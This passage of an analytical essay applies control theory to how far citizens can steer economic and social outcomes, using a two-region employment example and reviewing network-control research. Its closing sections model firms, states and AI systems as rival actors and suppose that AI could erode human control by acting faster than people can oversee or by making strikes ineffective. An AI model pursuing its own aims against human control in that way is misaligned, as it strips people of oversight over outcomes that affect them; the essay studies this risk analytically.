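A shorter version of the training example makes the problem easy to see. Suppose the budget affects employment in both regions directly, one period later, and the South keeps slightly more of its employment than the North:

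```
x2(k+1) = 0.50 x2(k) + u(k)
x3(k+1) = 0.51 x3(k) + u(k)
```

Effort is the sum of the squared lever settings over time, which control theorists call control energy. A budget of 3 followed by one of −1 takes an effort of 10. If the country starts at the baseline and the government has two periods, the cheapest plans for three different aims are:

| Aim after two periods | Budget, period 1 | Budget, period 2 | Effort |
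|---|---|---|---|
| Average employment 1 higher | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| North 1 unit ahead of the South | −100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| North 1 unit ahead, average at the baseline | −100 | 50.5 | 12,550 |

All three aims pass the rank test. Changing the employment gap between the regions takes so much effort because the regions respond almost identically. The government has to push employment down by 100 units in both regions, then wait while the North recovers slightly faster than the South. After two periods, the North is 50 units below the baseline and the South is 51 below. Returning average employment to the baseline takes another 50.5 units of spending.

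Opening a gap of 1 in two periods takes an effort of 1/d², where d is the difference between the shares of employment that the two regions keep. If the other region keeps 0.5, the effort is 100 when the South keeps 0.6, 10,000 when it keeps 0.51, and 100 million when it keeps 0.5001, although the system passes the rank test in all three cases.

### The least-effort formula

Many plans can bring the outcomes to the same target. To find the cheapest one, let β be the difference between the target and the outcomes that would occur at the deadline if nobody used the levers:

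β = y* − CA^N x(0).

Let M be the matrix [CB, CAB, ..., CA^(N−1)B], and let U list the lever settings, latest first. A plan reaches the target if MU = β. Any plan is the sum of a combination of M's rows and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder has no effect on the outcomes but adds to the effort, so the cheapest plan has no remainder. It must have the form U = M^T v, where MM^T v = β. Since MM^T is the output Gramian CWC^T, whose inverse exists whenever the outcomes pass the test over N periods, the least effort is

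E = β^T (CWC^T)^(−1) β.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Energy cost for target control of complex networks*, derive the same result by another route and give the setting for each period:

u(k) = B^T (A^T)^(N−k−1) C^T (CWC^T)^(−1) β.

The plan that takes the least effort uses a lever most when it has the most effect. A unit of spending in the second period raises average employment at the deadline by 1, while a unit in the first period raises it by only 0.505, because about half the effect has faded by then. The plan therefore divides spending between the first and second periods in the ratio 0.505 to 1.

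Doubling β quadruples the effort. If the outcomes would reach the target anyway, β is zero and so is the effort. But the formula covers only the effort of reaching the target. To hold average employment at 1 afterwards, the government has to keep the budget about 0.5 above its usual level, which takes an effort of about 0.25 per period. After four periods, it has put more effort into holding employment there than into raising it.

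### The worst case

For average employment and the gap together, the output Gramian over two periods is

```
 1.25503   −0.00505
−0.00505    0.00010
```

Inverting it shows that raising the average by a and putting the North ahead by g takes an effort of about

a² + 101ag + 12,550g².

Reaching a target one unit away takes an effort of at most 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the output Gramian. The Gramian is symmetric, so it has p eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Moving the outcomes one unit along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ takes an effort of 1/μ. Any other target at that distance is a mixture of these directions, and its effort is a weighted average of the values of 1/μ, so it can't exceed the largest of them, 1/μ_min.

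In the example, the eigenvalues are about 1.255 and 0.00008. The effort therefore ranges from 0.80, for a direction that is almost entirely a change in the average, to 12,550, for one that is almost entirely a change in the gap.

Many targets take a lot of effort to reach. Averaged over all directions, the effort is at least 1/p of the worst case, here at least 6,275. Even a small change in a high-effort direction can add a lot. Increasing the average by 1 while keeping the regions equal takes an effort of 1, but also putting the North 0.1 ahead takes 137. Duan and colleagues sampled about 90,000 targets at the same distance in a three-node network, and about 65% of them needed more than three-quarters of the maximum effort.

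Unlike the rank, the worst-case effort depends on the units. If the gap were measured in hundredths of the present unit, opening a gap of one new unit without changing the average would take an effort of only 1.26. The worst-case figure is therefore meaningful only if one unit of each outcome matters about equally to people.

### Dropping targets

Removing an outcome from the list of targets can't raise the worst-case effort, because every plan that worked before still works. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino studied how much it helps in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* by varying the number of targets while keeping the same inputs. In a three-node example, bringing all three nodes to chosen values took an effort of 382, while bringing only one to its chosen value took 66.3, about a sixth as much. These figures are for one particular manoeuvre, not the worst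 case.

For larger networks, they calculated the worst case with every node as a target and then with smaller and smaller random sets, down to a tenth of the nodes. They typically drew 50 sets of each size. The average logarithm of the worst-case effort fell along a nearly straight line, with slope η:

log E_max ≈ constant + η × (share of nodes that are targets).

The effort itself therefore fell exponentially. If dropping half the targets divides the effort by 100 in one network, it divides the effort by 10,000 in a network with twice the η.

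The value of η depended most on the structure of the network. Klickstein and colleagues generated 50 random networks for each combination of settings. When they made the number of links per node much more unequal, so that a few hubs had most of the links, η increased by a factor of ten to twenty. Cutting the share of nodes that received inputs from a half to a fifth only doubled η, as did shortening the available time by a factor of 10,000.

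Real networks, including food webs, circuits and social networks, showed the same exponential pattern. But the effort needed to control every node in a network was a poor predictor of the effort needed to control only some of them. One electronic circuit took more effort to control than a metabolic network when every node was a target, but less when fewer than 60% of nodes were.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to control only a few outcomes, but the simulations had far more inputs relative to network size than any society has. In most of them, about half the nodes received their own input. A country with a few thousand public levers and tens of millions of people is far below even the lower figure of a fifth. Klickstein and colleagues suggest that relatively few inputs could control a large network if the target set is the right size. The trend in η supports part of this,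 because dropping targets saves proportionately more effort when there are fewer inputs. But that is mainly because full control with few inputs takes so much effort, and the effort left after a large saving can still be impossibly large.

Some of these networks also needed more precise calculations than ordinary computer arithmetic allows, which keeps about 16 digits. Klickstein and colleagues used software that kept the errors in a key step to about 10^−100 or less. No government can set its policies that precisely. Even in the two-region example, the plan that opens the gap and restores the average relies on two large pushes cancelling each other. If either budget is 1% off, average employment misses its target by about half a unit, which is half the size of the gap the plan was meant to open.

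### Distance from the levers

Two equally long lists of outcomes can take very different amounts of effort to steer. Steering average employment takes an effort of 0.80, while steering the regional gap takes 10,000, although each is a single outcome. Duan and colleagues found that the effort needed for sets with the same number of target nodes can differ by several orders of magnitude. They studied only networks whose links are equally strong in both directions.

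Chen and Yong (2019), in *Optimizing target nodes selection for the control energy of directed complex networks*, asked which targets take the least effort when the driver nodes are fixed. In a chain of six nodes with one driver at its head, the best four targets are the first four nodes. In a chain of nine with drivers at nodes 1, 4 and 7, the best six are those drivers and the nodes immediately after them. Chen and Yong confirmed these answers by trying every possible set. They then used a search algorithm to choose targets in larger networks, and compared the average effort with that of random sets of the same size:

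| Network | Nodes | Best set found | Random sets, 10 draws | Random sets, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network with hubs | 300 | 265,000 | 81 million | 148 million |
| Electronic circuit | 122 | 1,990 | 23,400 | 174 million |
| Food web | 19 | 37 | 807 | 146,000 |
| Social influence | 231 | 4,110 | 19,000 | 149,000 |

Chen and Yong conclude that their method beats random selection by a few orders of magnitude, but their averages for random sets suggest more caution. In the circuit, the average over 100 draws is more than 7,000 times the average over 10, so a few terrible sets must account for nearly all of the larger average. That average is 87,000 times the effort the chosen set takes, while the smaller one is only 12 times. For the social network, the ratios are 36 and 5. A careful choice avoids the terrible sets, but these averages don't show how much it improves on a typical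 set. The networks also had inputs at 40% of their nodes.

*Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Duan, Nishikawa and Motter, 2022) explains why distance matters in terms of locality, meaning that each node interacts strongly with only a small group of others. For each node, the paper counts the others whose influence on it could exceed 5% of its strongest interaction. On average, this group contained less than 5% of the nodes in every real and simulated network studied, and less than 1% in nearly 90% of them. The paper proves that in such networks the worst-case effort of full control grows almost exponentially or faster with the distance from the drivers to the farthest node. Keeping the effort manageable usually means acting directly on a significant share of the nodes.

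Their argument also applies to a shorter list of targets. Each diagonal entry of the output Gramian adds up the levers' squared effects on one target, and the smallest eigenvalue cannot exceed any of these entries. So if the levers barely affect even one target, steering takes a lot of effort in the worst case.

Distance here has to take account of the strength of the links as well as their number. In the original training example, where every link has strength 1, effects build up along the chain. With unlimited time, raising northern tax revenue by one unit takes less effort than raising training places. If the links have strength 0.1 instead, the order reverses:

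| Outcome raised by 1 | Effort, links of strength 1 | Effort, links of strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training places | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Employment, North | 0.34 | 34 |
| Tax revenue, North | 0.12 | 1,151 |

Chen and Yong suggest using their method to find the group of people whose opinions the driver nodes can most easily influence. This would help a propagandist, but it gives citizens no reason to care less about outcomes that are hard to reach.

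Locality helps more in societies whose points of control are widely spread. Duan, Nishikawa and Motter show that the best response to a local disturbance stays mostly near it, so local controllers using local information can do nearly as well as a central one. In their tests on an air transport network, however, they placed drivers in 2,200 of 2,290 cities. Local authorities, unions and firms might give a society many such points of control, but a single national budget does not.

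### Dividing strength between levers

If a society can strengthen some of its levers, which should it choose? Sato's controllability allocation scores answer this for a given set of levers and outcomes. Each lever i gets a weight p_i, and the weights add up to 1. The weight multiplies the lever's contribution to the output Gramian, which becomes

p_1W_1 + p_2W_2 + ... + p_mW_m,

where W_i is the output Gramian for lever i alone. One score chooses the weights that give the largest volume of outcomes within reach for one unit of effort. Another chooses the weights that give the lowest average effort over all targets one unit away.

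Suppose the government in the two-region example can strengthen its national training budget or a southern wage subsidy, and has one period to act. At full strength, a unit of the budget raises employment by 1 in both regions, and a unit of the subsidy raises it by 1 in the South alone. If the budget gets weight p, the volume score maximizes p(1 − p), so it gives the two levers equal weight. The average effort is

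(1 + p) / (2p(1 − p)),

which is lowest when the budget gets 41% of the weight and the subsidy 59%. At that point it is 2.9. If the government puts 90% into the national budget, the average effort rises to 10.6, because it then has little power to treat the regions differently.

Sato shows that a best division exists if at least one permitted division passes the rank test, and gives conditions under which it is unique. The framework can handle inputs spread over whole groups and outcomes that are group averages, but the numerical tests covered only the special case in which the inputs act directly on the targets.

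Sato tested whether a smaller model, containing only the target regions, would give nearly the same weights as the full model. The tests used linear models of how activity spreads between 90 brain regions, built from scans of 88 people. The weights were nearly the same over a short time. Over a period 100 times longer, the volume score became less reliable, and with 30 targets its five highest-ranked regions all changed. The top five under the average-effort score stayed the same. Sato did not stimulate any brains to check whether the recommended weights made them easier to steer.

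### Budgets, laws and deadlines

Levers have limits even when the total effort is affordable. Suppose the government can never move its budget more than L units from the usual level. From the baseline, the furthest it can move an outcome with row r is

L × (|rB| + |rAB| + |rA²B| + ...),

with one term for each period. It gets there by setting the budget at its upper or lower limit in every period, depending on which way each push works.

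With L = 1, the government in the two-region example can raise average employment by about 2 units, but it can't open a gap of more than 0.041 however long it waits, even though the rank for the two outcomes is still 2. For a government with limited levers, the range of values it can reach is more informative than whether it could reach every value without those limits.

Laws can also restrict which way a lever can move. If a law forbids cutting the training budget below its usual level, the government can only push employment up. Every extra unit of spending eventually favours the South, which keeps more of it, so from the baseline the government can never put the North ahead. The rank test does not detect this restriction because it assumes every lever can move both ways.

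Some laws fix how often people can use a lever. If parliament must set the same budget for both periods, the average and the gap always move in the same proportion, and the rank falls to 1. Over four periods, two budgets that each last two periods are enough to set both outcomes. But opening a gap of 1 with the average at the baseline then takes an effort of about 9,220, compared with 4,880 if the government can change its budget every period. Elections limit voters similarly, since voters must usually wait years to change their decision.

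More time reduces the effort, but often only up to a point. Opening a gap of 1, whatever the final average, takes an effort of 10,000 over two periods, 4,950 over three and about 3,300 with unlimited time. Waiting longer stops helping because the effect of an early push has faded by the deadline. Duan and colleagues derive how the worst-case effort depends on the time available in their undirected networks. If at least one part of the controllable system fades, the effort levels off at a constant. If no part fades but at least one persists without growing, the effort falls in inverse proportion to the time. If every part grows by itself, the effort falls exponentially, because a small early push grows too.

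When time is short, adding an input can save more effort than removing a target. Duan and colleagues compared one input steering nine nodes of a ten-node network with two inputs steering all ten. The single input took less effort when there was plenty of time, but the two inputs took less when there was little. A society facing a sudden crisis may therefore benefit more from keeping additional ways to intervene than from narrowing its aims.

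All these limits are fixed in advance. Limits that depend on how firms, other states or AI systems respond need a different kind of analysis.

### Money, votes and strikes

Squared effort is a suitable measure for many machines. For example, the heat that an electric current produces in a wire is proportional to the square of the current. Squaring also makes the mathematics easy by giving a formula for the plan with the least total squared effort. It is less clear that squared effort measures anything people care about in a society.

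For public spending, adding up the amounts is more natural than adding up their squares. The government can raise average employment by 1 by spending one extra unit in the last period, while opening the gap takes a budget cut of 100 units. The gap therefore takes 100 times as much effort as the average on this measure, and 12,550 times as much on the squared measure. The cut saves the treasury money, but workers lose their jobs, and neither measure includes their losses.

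One could add those losses to the quantity being minimized. Klickstein and colleagues tested a more general version that also penalized squared deviations of the network's variables, and the worst-case effort stayed at roughly the same order of magnitude. This suggests that effort can rise exponentially even when the damage along the way is counted, though their measure still squares every term.

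Squaring could make sense for votes if each additional vote is harder to win than the last. A campaign might start with people who nearly agree with it, then move on to people who agree less and less. If the difficulty of winning one more vote rises from zero in proportion to the number already won, the total effort rises with the square of that number. The larger problem is that a linear model cannot represent the effect of the votes, however one measures effort. In a two-party contest, going from 49% to 51% changes who governs, but going from 40% to 49% does not.

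Strikes become harder to sustain as workers run out of savings. A squared measure of effort reflects this, but it wrongly treats a very short strike as taking almost no effort. A strike also cannot have a negative length, so workers can only increase it from a baseline of zero.

Adding votes, strikes and budgets together requires weighting them against each other. The sum of squares can be replaced with u^T R u, where the matrix R gives each lever its own weight, and the least-effort formula still holds if BR^(−1)B^T replaces BB^T in the Gramian. But somebody has to decide how many days of striking equal one unit of public spending, and a day's lost pay hurts a poor worker more than a rich one. It is therefore safer to compare the same lever, used by the same people, at different times.

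Such a comparison could detect losses that the rank test misses. Kulveit and colleagues expect strikes to lose force as AI replaces human labour. Suppose dockworkers can shut down a port by striking, and automation then cuts the effect of each day's strike to a tenth. They now need ten times as much striking to get the same result, which is a hundred times the effort on the squared measure. If all of them were already striking, they can no longer get that result within the same time. The port's traffic would still pass the rank test as an outcome the dockworkers control.

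## What must be known before the test can be run on a real society

To discover that automation has cut the effect of a dock strike to a tenth, someone has to measure the port's traffic and know how much a one-day strike used to reduce it. The training example provided such knowledge in the matrices A and B and the starting state. In a real society, people have to estimate all three. They need measurements that reveal the outcomes and a model of the levers' effects that is at least roughly right.

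### Working out outcomes from measurements

Functional observability is the ability to work out chosen quantities from the available measurements without knowing the whole state. Let the measurements be m = Sx, where each row of S describes one published statistic. After subtracting the known effects of the levers, the next period's measurements are SAx, those of the period after are SA²x, and so on. Let O be the matrix that stacks S, SA, ..., SA^(n−1) on top of one another. The measurements reveal the outcomes y = Cx if and only if

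rank [O; C] = rank O,

where [O; C] is O with the rows of C added underneath. If the extra rows don't raise the rank, every outcome is a weighted sum of quantities that the measurements already reveal.

In the shorter version of the training example, the budget directly affects employment in both regions. Suppose each region keeps half its employment from one period to the next, and the country publishes only total employment. Then S = [1 1] and SA = [0.5 0.5], so O has rank 1. Adding the row for southern employment, [0 1], raises the rank to 2, so southern employment cannot be worked out from the published totals. With the budget at its usual level, the country publishes 4, then 2, then 1, whether it starts with 3 extra units of employment in the North and 1 in the South or with 1 in the North and 3 in the South.

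If the South keeps 0.6 of its employment instead, SA becomes [0.5 0.6] and the total does reveal southern employment:

x3(k) = 10[m(k+1) − 2u(k)] − 5m(k).

But if each published total may be wrong by 0.1, the estimate for the South may be wrong by 1.5. The regions differ enough to make inference possible, but too little to make it reliable. Steering the gap took enormous effort for the same reason.

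*Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) turns the rank test into a condition on links. If every target has a link to itself, the targets' values can be determined from the sensor readings, for almost all link strengths, if and only if a path leads from each target to some sensor. Finding the smallest sufficient set of sensors is NP-hard, but a greedy method gets close to the minimum number.

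Estimating only part of the state can also save a lot of calculation. In one example from Montanari and colleagues, two sensors measure two of a network's ten variables. Reconstructing the whole state requires estimating the other eight, while inferring a single target requires estimating only two. With only one sensor, the target can still be inferred, but the estimator must track seven variables. They also use the method to estimate how many people are infected in places with little testing, using data from places with more.

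The same test can be used to detect privacy risks. If C describes something personal, such as a citizen's health, passing the test means that anyone with the measurements can work it out.

### Inference and steering as mirror images

Transposing a system reverses all its links and replaces its sensors with levers. Kalman showed that the sensors reveal the original system's whole state if and only if the levers can control the transposed system's whole state.

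Montanari, Duan and Motter (2025) show in *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* that only one direction of this duality carries over to chosen quantities. If a quantity can be determined from the measurements, the levers of the transposed system can steer it. The converse can fail, as it does for the two regions that each keep half their employment. There are no links between the regions to reverse, so transposing the system only turns the statistic that adds up their employment into a budget that pushes both regions equally. That budget can bring southern employment to any value, but southern employment cannot be determined from total employment.

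The difference arises because someone steering the South can let the North end up anywhere, while someone trying to infer southern employment from the total has to rule out that the North accounts for it.

For quantities that the transposed system's levers can steer, the converse holds if and only if the quantities stay the same when the state moves in a direction those levers cannot reach. Here, the unreachable direction raises employment in one region and lowers it equally in the other, which changes southern employment but not the total. Montanari and colleagues found in 2023 that, for almost all link strengths, the converse holds if every target has a link to itself. The two regions have such links, and the converse fails here only because their shares are exactly equal.

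Where the two problems match, a method for placing levers also works for placing sensors, but one problem can still be harder than the other. In the 2025 paper, Montanari and colleagues simulate chains of nodes with a lever or a sensor at one end, and choose the sum of all the nodes as the target. As the chain grows, steering the sum takes no more effort, because the links pass things along without changing the total. But inferring the sum gets harder, because the distant nodes barely affect the sensor.

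### Steering with feedback

The least-effort plan sets every lever in advance. If the model is slightly wrong or something unexpected happens, the outcomes miss their targets. Feedback prevents much of this error by adjusting the levers as new measurements arrive.

Suppose the government wants to hold average employment 1 unit above the baseline. It believes that employment keeps 0.5 of its value each period, but the true share is 0.6. Three ways of setting the budget give different results:

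| Budget | Where average employment settles |
|---|---|
| 1 in the first period, then 0.5 in every period | 1.25 |
| 1 minus half of present employment | 1.11 |
| Last period's budget, plus 0.25 for each unit by which employment then fell short | 1.00 |

The third rule reaches the target for any true share from 0 up to 0.75, so the government needs only a rough model. It still needs some model, because if it added 0.5 for each unit of shortfall instead of 0.25, employment would swing more and more widely around the target.

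Feedback requires both abilities, because the government must be able to move the outcomes with its levers and work out from its measurements how far to move them. It has to infer the lever setting that its rule prescribes, and that setting may depend on more than the outcome. In the original training example, the rule for northern employment depends on x1 + 0.25x2. If the government measures only northern employment, it can work out the number of training places from two successive employment figures and its last budget.

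Montanari and colleagues prove that the government can design the rule as if it could measure everything, then separately design a way to estimate the setting. This works if the setting can be determined from the measurements and the outcomes depend only on variables the levers can reach. In their five-variable example, the lever cannot control the whole state, but a controller that tracks one extra variable brings the target to 1 and holds it there.

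They also present the second condition as necessary for choosing how quickly the outcomes settle, which seems too strict. In the two-region example, southern employment depends on the regional gap, which no budget can affect. Yet a budget of −0.3 times southern employment reduces the share of any southern deviation that remains from 0.5 to 0.2, whatever happens in the North.

### Applications to economies, banks and firms

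Several groups have used ideas from control theory to study economic policy, bank lending and networks of firms. In *Policy and Controllability under Rational Expectations*, Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella (2009) ask when a government can steer an economy whose people look ahead. In *A research on driver nodes identification in Chinese interbank networks*, Zhi, Ouyang and Xue (2022) look for the banks through which someone could steer a banking system. *Intervention scenarios to enhance knowledge transfer in a network of firm* (2020) is about which firms to support to keep others from leaving a network, and *Control of Dynamic Financial Networks (The Extended Version)* (2022) examines how cash injections could stop bank failures from spreading.

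| Study | Data | Levers | Aim | Whole state or chosen outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes Hallett and colleagues | None; a general linear model | Policy instruments and announcements | Bring economic variables to target values | Every variable in the model |
| Zhi and colleagues | Chinese interbank lending, 2008–2014 | Interventions at driver banks | Steer the banking system | Whole state |
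| *Intervention scenarios to enhance knowledge transfer in a network of firm* | A network of firms | Interventions at driver firms | Keep firms' knowledge high enough that they stay | Whole state, when choosing drivers |
| *Control of Dynamic Financial Networks (The Extended Version)* | Numerical examples | An authority's cash injections | Prevent a cascade of failures | Chosen outcome, but no rank test |

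Zhi and colleagues find that a fraction of the banks is enough to steer the whole system, and that these are often neither the largest nor the most closely connected. That would matter to regulators, who tend to watch the largest banks. But *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017) reports that this way of choosing drivers generally tends to avoid hubs, in models as well as in real networks. The finding may therefore be due more to the method than to the Chinese banking system. Galbiati, Delpini and Battiston, in *The power to control*, suggest that regulators combine controllability with centrality, which measures the importance of a node's position in the network.

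A regulator wants to keep losses small and credit flowing, and has little reason to control every bank's position. Sato shows that judging levers only by their effect on chosen outcomes can completely change which ones should be strongest, so the drivers for a whole banking system may be the wrong places to intervene against losses. The study of firms has the same problem. It aims to keep knowledge above the level at which firms leave, but it selects drivers for control of the entire network. The two ways it compares of ranking these drivers also pick mostly different firms.

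The work on cash injections comes closer to output control. Its simulations suggest that small, targeted payments can prevent a cascade, and it provides feedback rules for setting them. *Reverse stress testing interbank networks* looks for the smallest shocks to banks' balance sheets that would cause a given level of losses. Both start from an outcome that regulators care about, but neither establishes which combinations of outcomes a regulator could reach.

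The 2025 papers by Sato and by Montanari and colleagues develop theory for controlling chosen outcomes, but they test it on brain networks and simulated networks. None of the studies reviewed here applies the rank test for outcomes to measured data from an economy.

### Nodes with dynamics of their own

Liu, Slotine and Barabási concluded in 2011 that many real networks need separate levers for a large share of their nodes. They worked in continuous time and assumed that a node without incoming influences keeps its value forever, unless the data include a link from the node to itself.

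Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, object that real nodes rarely behave like this. Animals die, proteins break down and neurons return to their resting activity. The assumption also rules out stability, meaning the network can't settle down by itself. If no node has a link to itself, the diagonal of A contains only zeros, so the eigenvalues add up to zero and any part of the system that fades must be balanced by another that grows.

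If every node fades at its own rate, a single lever structurally controls any network. To prove this, it is enough to find one set of link strengths that passes Kalman's test. If the lever pushes every node and the links between nodes are set to zero, the determinant in that test is the product of all the differences between the nodes' rates, which is nonzero if no two rates are equal. For the two regions, this product is r3 − r2, the same factor that appeared in the structural test. Cowan and colleagues extend the result to a lever that acts on a smaller set of nodes, provided that every other node is downstream of that set.

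The number of drivers therefore depends as much on what is assumed about the nodes' own dynamics as on the pattern of links. This applies to the Chinese banks if the study left out their own dynamics, and to the students and prison inmates whose trust networks Gao and colleagues studied. Peruzzo and colleagues use this dependence to design structurally controllable networks by adding internal dynamics to selected nodes.

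Cowan and colleagues accept that nodes hardly fade over a short enough time. An analyst studying a week's change in the budget could reasonably treat employment as lasting. But structural tests distinguish only between zero and nonzero rates, so they can't represent a rate that is merely small.

A better reply is to stop counting drivers. Cowan and colleagues call their own conclusion that a single lever is enough "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They argue that it matters more whether a system is almost uncontrollable, because steering it may then take excessive inputs, and feedback becomes sensitive to disturbances and to errors in the model. Their objection does not affect a rank test that uses measured strengths, an estimate of effort, or the separate-routes condition for following chosen paths, which ignores nodes' links to themselves.

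### Missing and false links

Liu and Barabási list three things that a full analysis needs: an accurate map of the links, the precise strength of each link, and the laws governing how the parts affect one another. They note that researchers lack at least one of these for most complex systems. In 2016, for example, maps of interactions between human proteins covered less than 20% of the possible interactions.

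Maps of economies can also omit links, which can make a controllable outcome look uncontrollable. Suppose northern workers' spending raises employment in the South, with each extra unit of northern employment adding 0.1 to southern employment in the next period. The government in the original training example can then steer the regional gap, although opening a gap of 1 in four periods takes an effort of about 31, compared with about 0.4 for raising the average by 1. An economist who missed the link would wrongly conclude that the gap was uncontrollable.

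If targets pass the structural test on a map with missing links, they also pass on the complete map, because the missing links could have strengths close to zero and most strengths give the same result. A failure on an incomplete map is much less reliable. This is a risk for privacy, because an incomplete map can make a citizen's affairs look out of the government's reach when they are not.

False links are more dangerous for a measure of control because they can make a network pass the test when it should fail. Owusu Peprah and Wang (2025) map the network of mid-size and large US banks from 1984 to 2024. They link banks by how similar their exposures are, so two banks with exposures in the same proportions get the highest possible score even if neither has ever lent to the other. Such a map could help find banks that would suffer from the same shock, but it would be a poor guide to whether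 a payment to one bank would reach another.

Links also change. *Social dynamics of financial networks* (Kobayashi and Takaguchi, 2017) describes the risk in interbank markets as the product of a huge number of temporary transactions. A map of one day's loans contains fewer links than a map of the month around it, and adding links can never raise the number of drivers needed for full structural control. The same banks may seem to need fewer drivers only because the map covers a longer period. In the study of firms, the drivers were chosen before any firm had left, so the map becomes less accurate as firms leave, which is the situation it is meant to prevent.

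Regulators can collect data more often and repeat the test on every plausible map. If the outcomes pass on all of them, the missing data matter less. If the results differ, comparing the maps shows which links are worth measuring.

### Large changes

Linear models become less accurate as a system moves away from its baseline, as a stick balanced on one hand shows. Treating the stick's mass as concentrated at its top, Liu and Barabási obtain

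L × (angular acceleration) = g sin θ − a cos θ,

where L is the stick's length, θ its angle from the vertical, g the strength of gravity and a the hand's horizontal acceleration. When the stick is nearly upright, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1. The resulting linear model passes Kalman's test, which fits the fact that people can balance sticks.

At 30 degrees, the linear model overstates the hand's effect by about 15%. At 90 degrees, cos θ is zero, so moving the hand sideways has no immediate effect on the angle, but the stick is still controllable in the linear model. Similarly, a training budget may raise employment reliably until nearly everyone who can work has a job.

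*Why we live in hierarchies* repeats the usual defence of linear models, that linear and nonlinear systems are similar in many respects when it comes to control. A more exact result is that if the linear model at an equilibrium passes Kalman's test, suitable inputs can steer the real system between states close enough to that equilibrium. A real system may still be steerable if its linear model fails the test. For example, a linear model of a parked car implies that it cannot move sideways, but drivers shift it sideways by combining turns with forward and backward movements.

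This defence covers small policy changes in a fairly stable society. For larger changes, researchers can fit a new linear model at each stage, as engineers do for a rocket that gets lighter as it burns fuel. They could then detect a gradual loss of control after it had begun, but a model fitted to the present could not show whether the loss would continue. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which human labour hardly matters, but present data come from one that depends on it heavily.

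### The Lucas critique

People also change their behaviour when policy changes. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economists could not rely on relationships estimated under one policy to predict what would happen under another. Estrella and Fuhrer explain that people who look ahead base their decisions partly on forecasts of what policymakers will do, so a visible change in how policymakers act should change those forecasts.

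Suppose the government has only ever raised its training budget for one period at a time, and economists estimate that each extra training place raises northern employment by 1. The government then makes the increase permanent. Employers realise they can rely on public training and cut their own by half a place for each public one, so the link falls from 1 to 0.5. Northern employment still passes the rank test, but raising it by a given amount now takes four times the effort. If employers cut a full place for each public one, the link disappears and northern employment fails the test.

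Hughes Hallett and colleagues reply by including expectations in the model. The outcomes in each period depend on the previous period's outcomes, the levers, and what people expect the next period's outcomes to be. The conditions for control are much the same as before, and Tinbergen's rule still applies to reaching chosen targets in every period.

Expectations can even add to the government's power, because an announcement about the future affects behaviour now. Suppose employers respond to the present budget u and to the budget a that the government announces for the next period:

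North = u + 0.5a

South = u + 0.3a

Without announcements, the government can only move employment in the two regions together. If it announces a future budget of 5 and sets the present budget at −1.5, northern employment rises by 1 and southern employment stays at the baseline. Hughes Hallett, Di Bartolomeo and Acocella (2012), in *A general theory of controllability and expectations anchoring for small-open economies*, again conclude that expectations can strengthen control in some circumstances.

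Acocella (2010), in *Rational expectations and economic policy*, claims that this line of research overcomes the Lucas critique. The research does answer the claim that forward-looking people always make policy useless. But Lucas objected that estimated relationships would change when policy changes, and the 2009 model keeps the strengths of its links constant. The reply therefore works only if expectations are the sole reason behaviour changes and the model describes them correctly. Hughes Hallett and colleagues also exclude variables on which shocks have permanent effects. They note that a standard model in which inflation has no lasting effect on unemployment would not be controllable in the long run.

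Their announcements also work only while people believe them. Hughes Hallett and colleagues point out that an announcement can work even if the government never carries it out, as long as people expect it to at the time. A government that announced a budget of 5 and then spent nothing extra could open the regional gap once. Employers who remembered this would pay less attention to the next announcement, and when they ignored announcements altogether, the government would again be unable to move the regions separately.

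## When firms, states and AI systems pull the same outcomes

Employers who ignore a government's announcements weaken its control merely by reacting to policy. Firms, foreign states and AI systems may also have aims of their own, and levers with which to pursue them. To include them, we can divide the levers into two groups:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B_h u_h(k) + B_o u_o(k).

The list u_h contains the levers that people hold, where "people" means the group whose control is being assessed, such as a country's citizens acting through their government. The list u_o contains all other actors' levers. The rank test for people uses only A, B_h and C, so its result is the same whether the other actors do nothing or win every contest.

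In the simplest contest, there is one outcome, y = u_h + u_o, where u_h is people's push and u_o is the other actors' push. People pass the rank test because their push changes y. Suppose people can push up to 3 units in either direction, the others can push up to 1, and people see the others' push before they act. To bring y to a target y*, people must set u_h = y* − u_o. If the others push away from the target, u_h may have to be 1 unit larger in size than y*. People's guaranteed range, the values of y they can secure whatever the others do within their limits, is therefore −2 to 2.

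| Others' limit | People see the push first | People must move first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any value from −3 to 3 | Any value from −3 to 3 |
| 1 | Any value from −2 to 2 | Within 1 of a chosen value |
| 2 | Any value from −1 to 1 | Within 2 of a chosen value |
| 3 | Only 0 | Within 3 of a chosen value |
| 4 | No exact value, but y stays between −1 and 1 | Within 4 of a chosen value |

The rank is 1 in every row.

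### Who moves first

People who move first can only choose the middle of a band of outcomes, because the others then decide where in the band the outcome ends up. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) draws the same distinction between acting first and responding, but for machines. In classical robust control, one rule fixed in advance must work against every disturbance. The paper considers an easier problem, in which the response can differ for each disturbance.

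People often learn that a firm, state or AI system has pushed an outcome only by seeing the effects. Suppose the outcome keeps half its value each period, and these other actors can together push it by up to 1 unit per period. If people can adjust their lever every period, they can correct for every push except the latest, so the outcome stays within 1 unit of their target. If they can adjust it only every four periods, the outcome can move up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875 units from the target before they can respond.

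AI could therefore reduce people's control by acting faster than they do, even if it never pushes outcomes harder. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large-scale and complex for people to oversee closely.

### Cancelling and blocking other actors' pushes

After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure made its thrusters misfire, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters had to counteract them until Nauka ran out of fuel. Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, use this case to introduce the general problem of a system in which some actuators start producing arbitrary inputs, up to the limits of their hardware. The controller can see these inputs but can't stop them.

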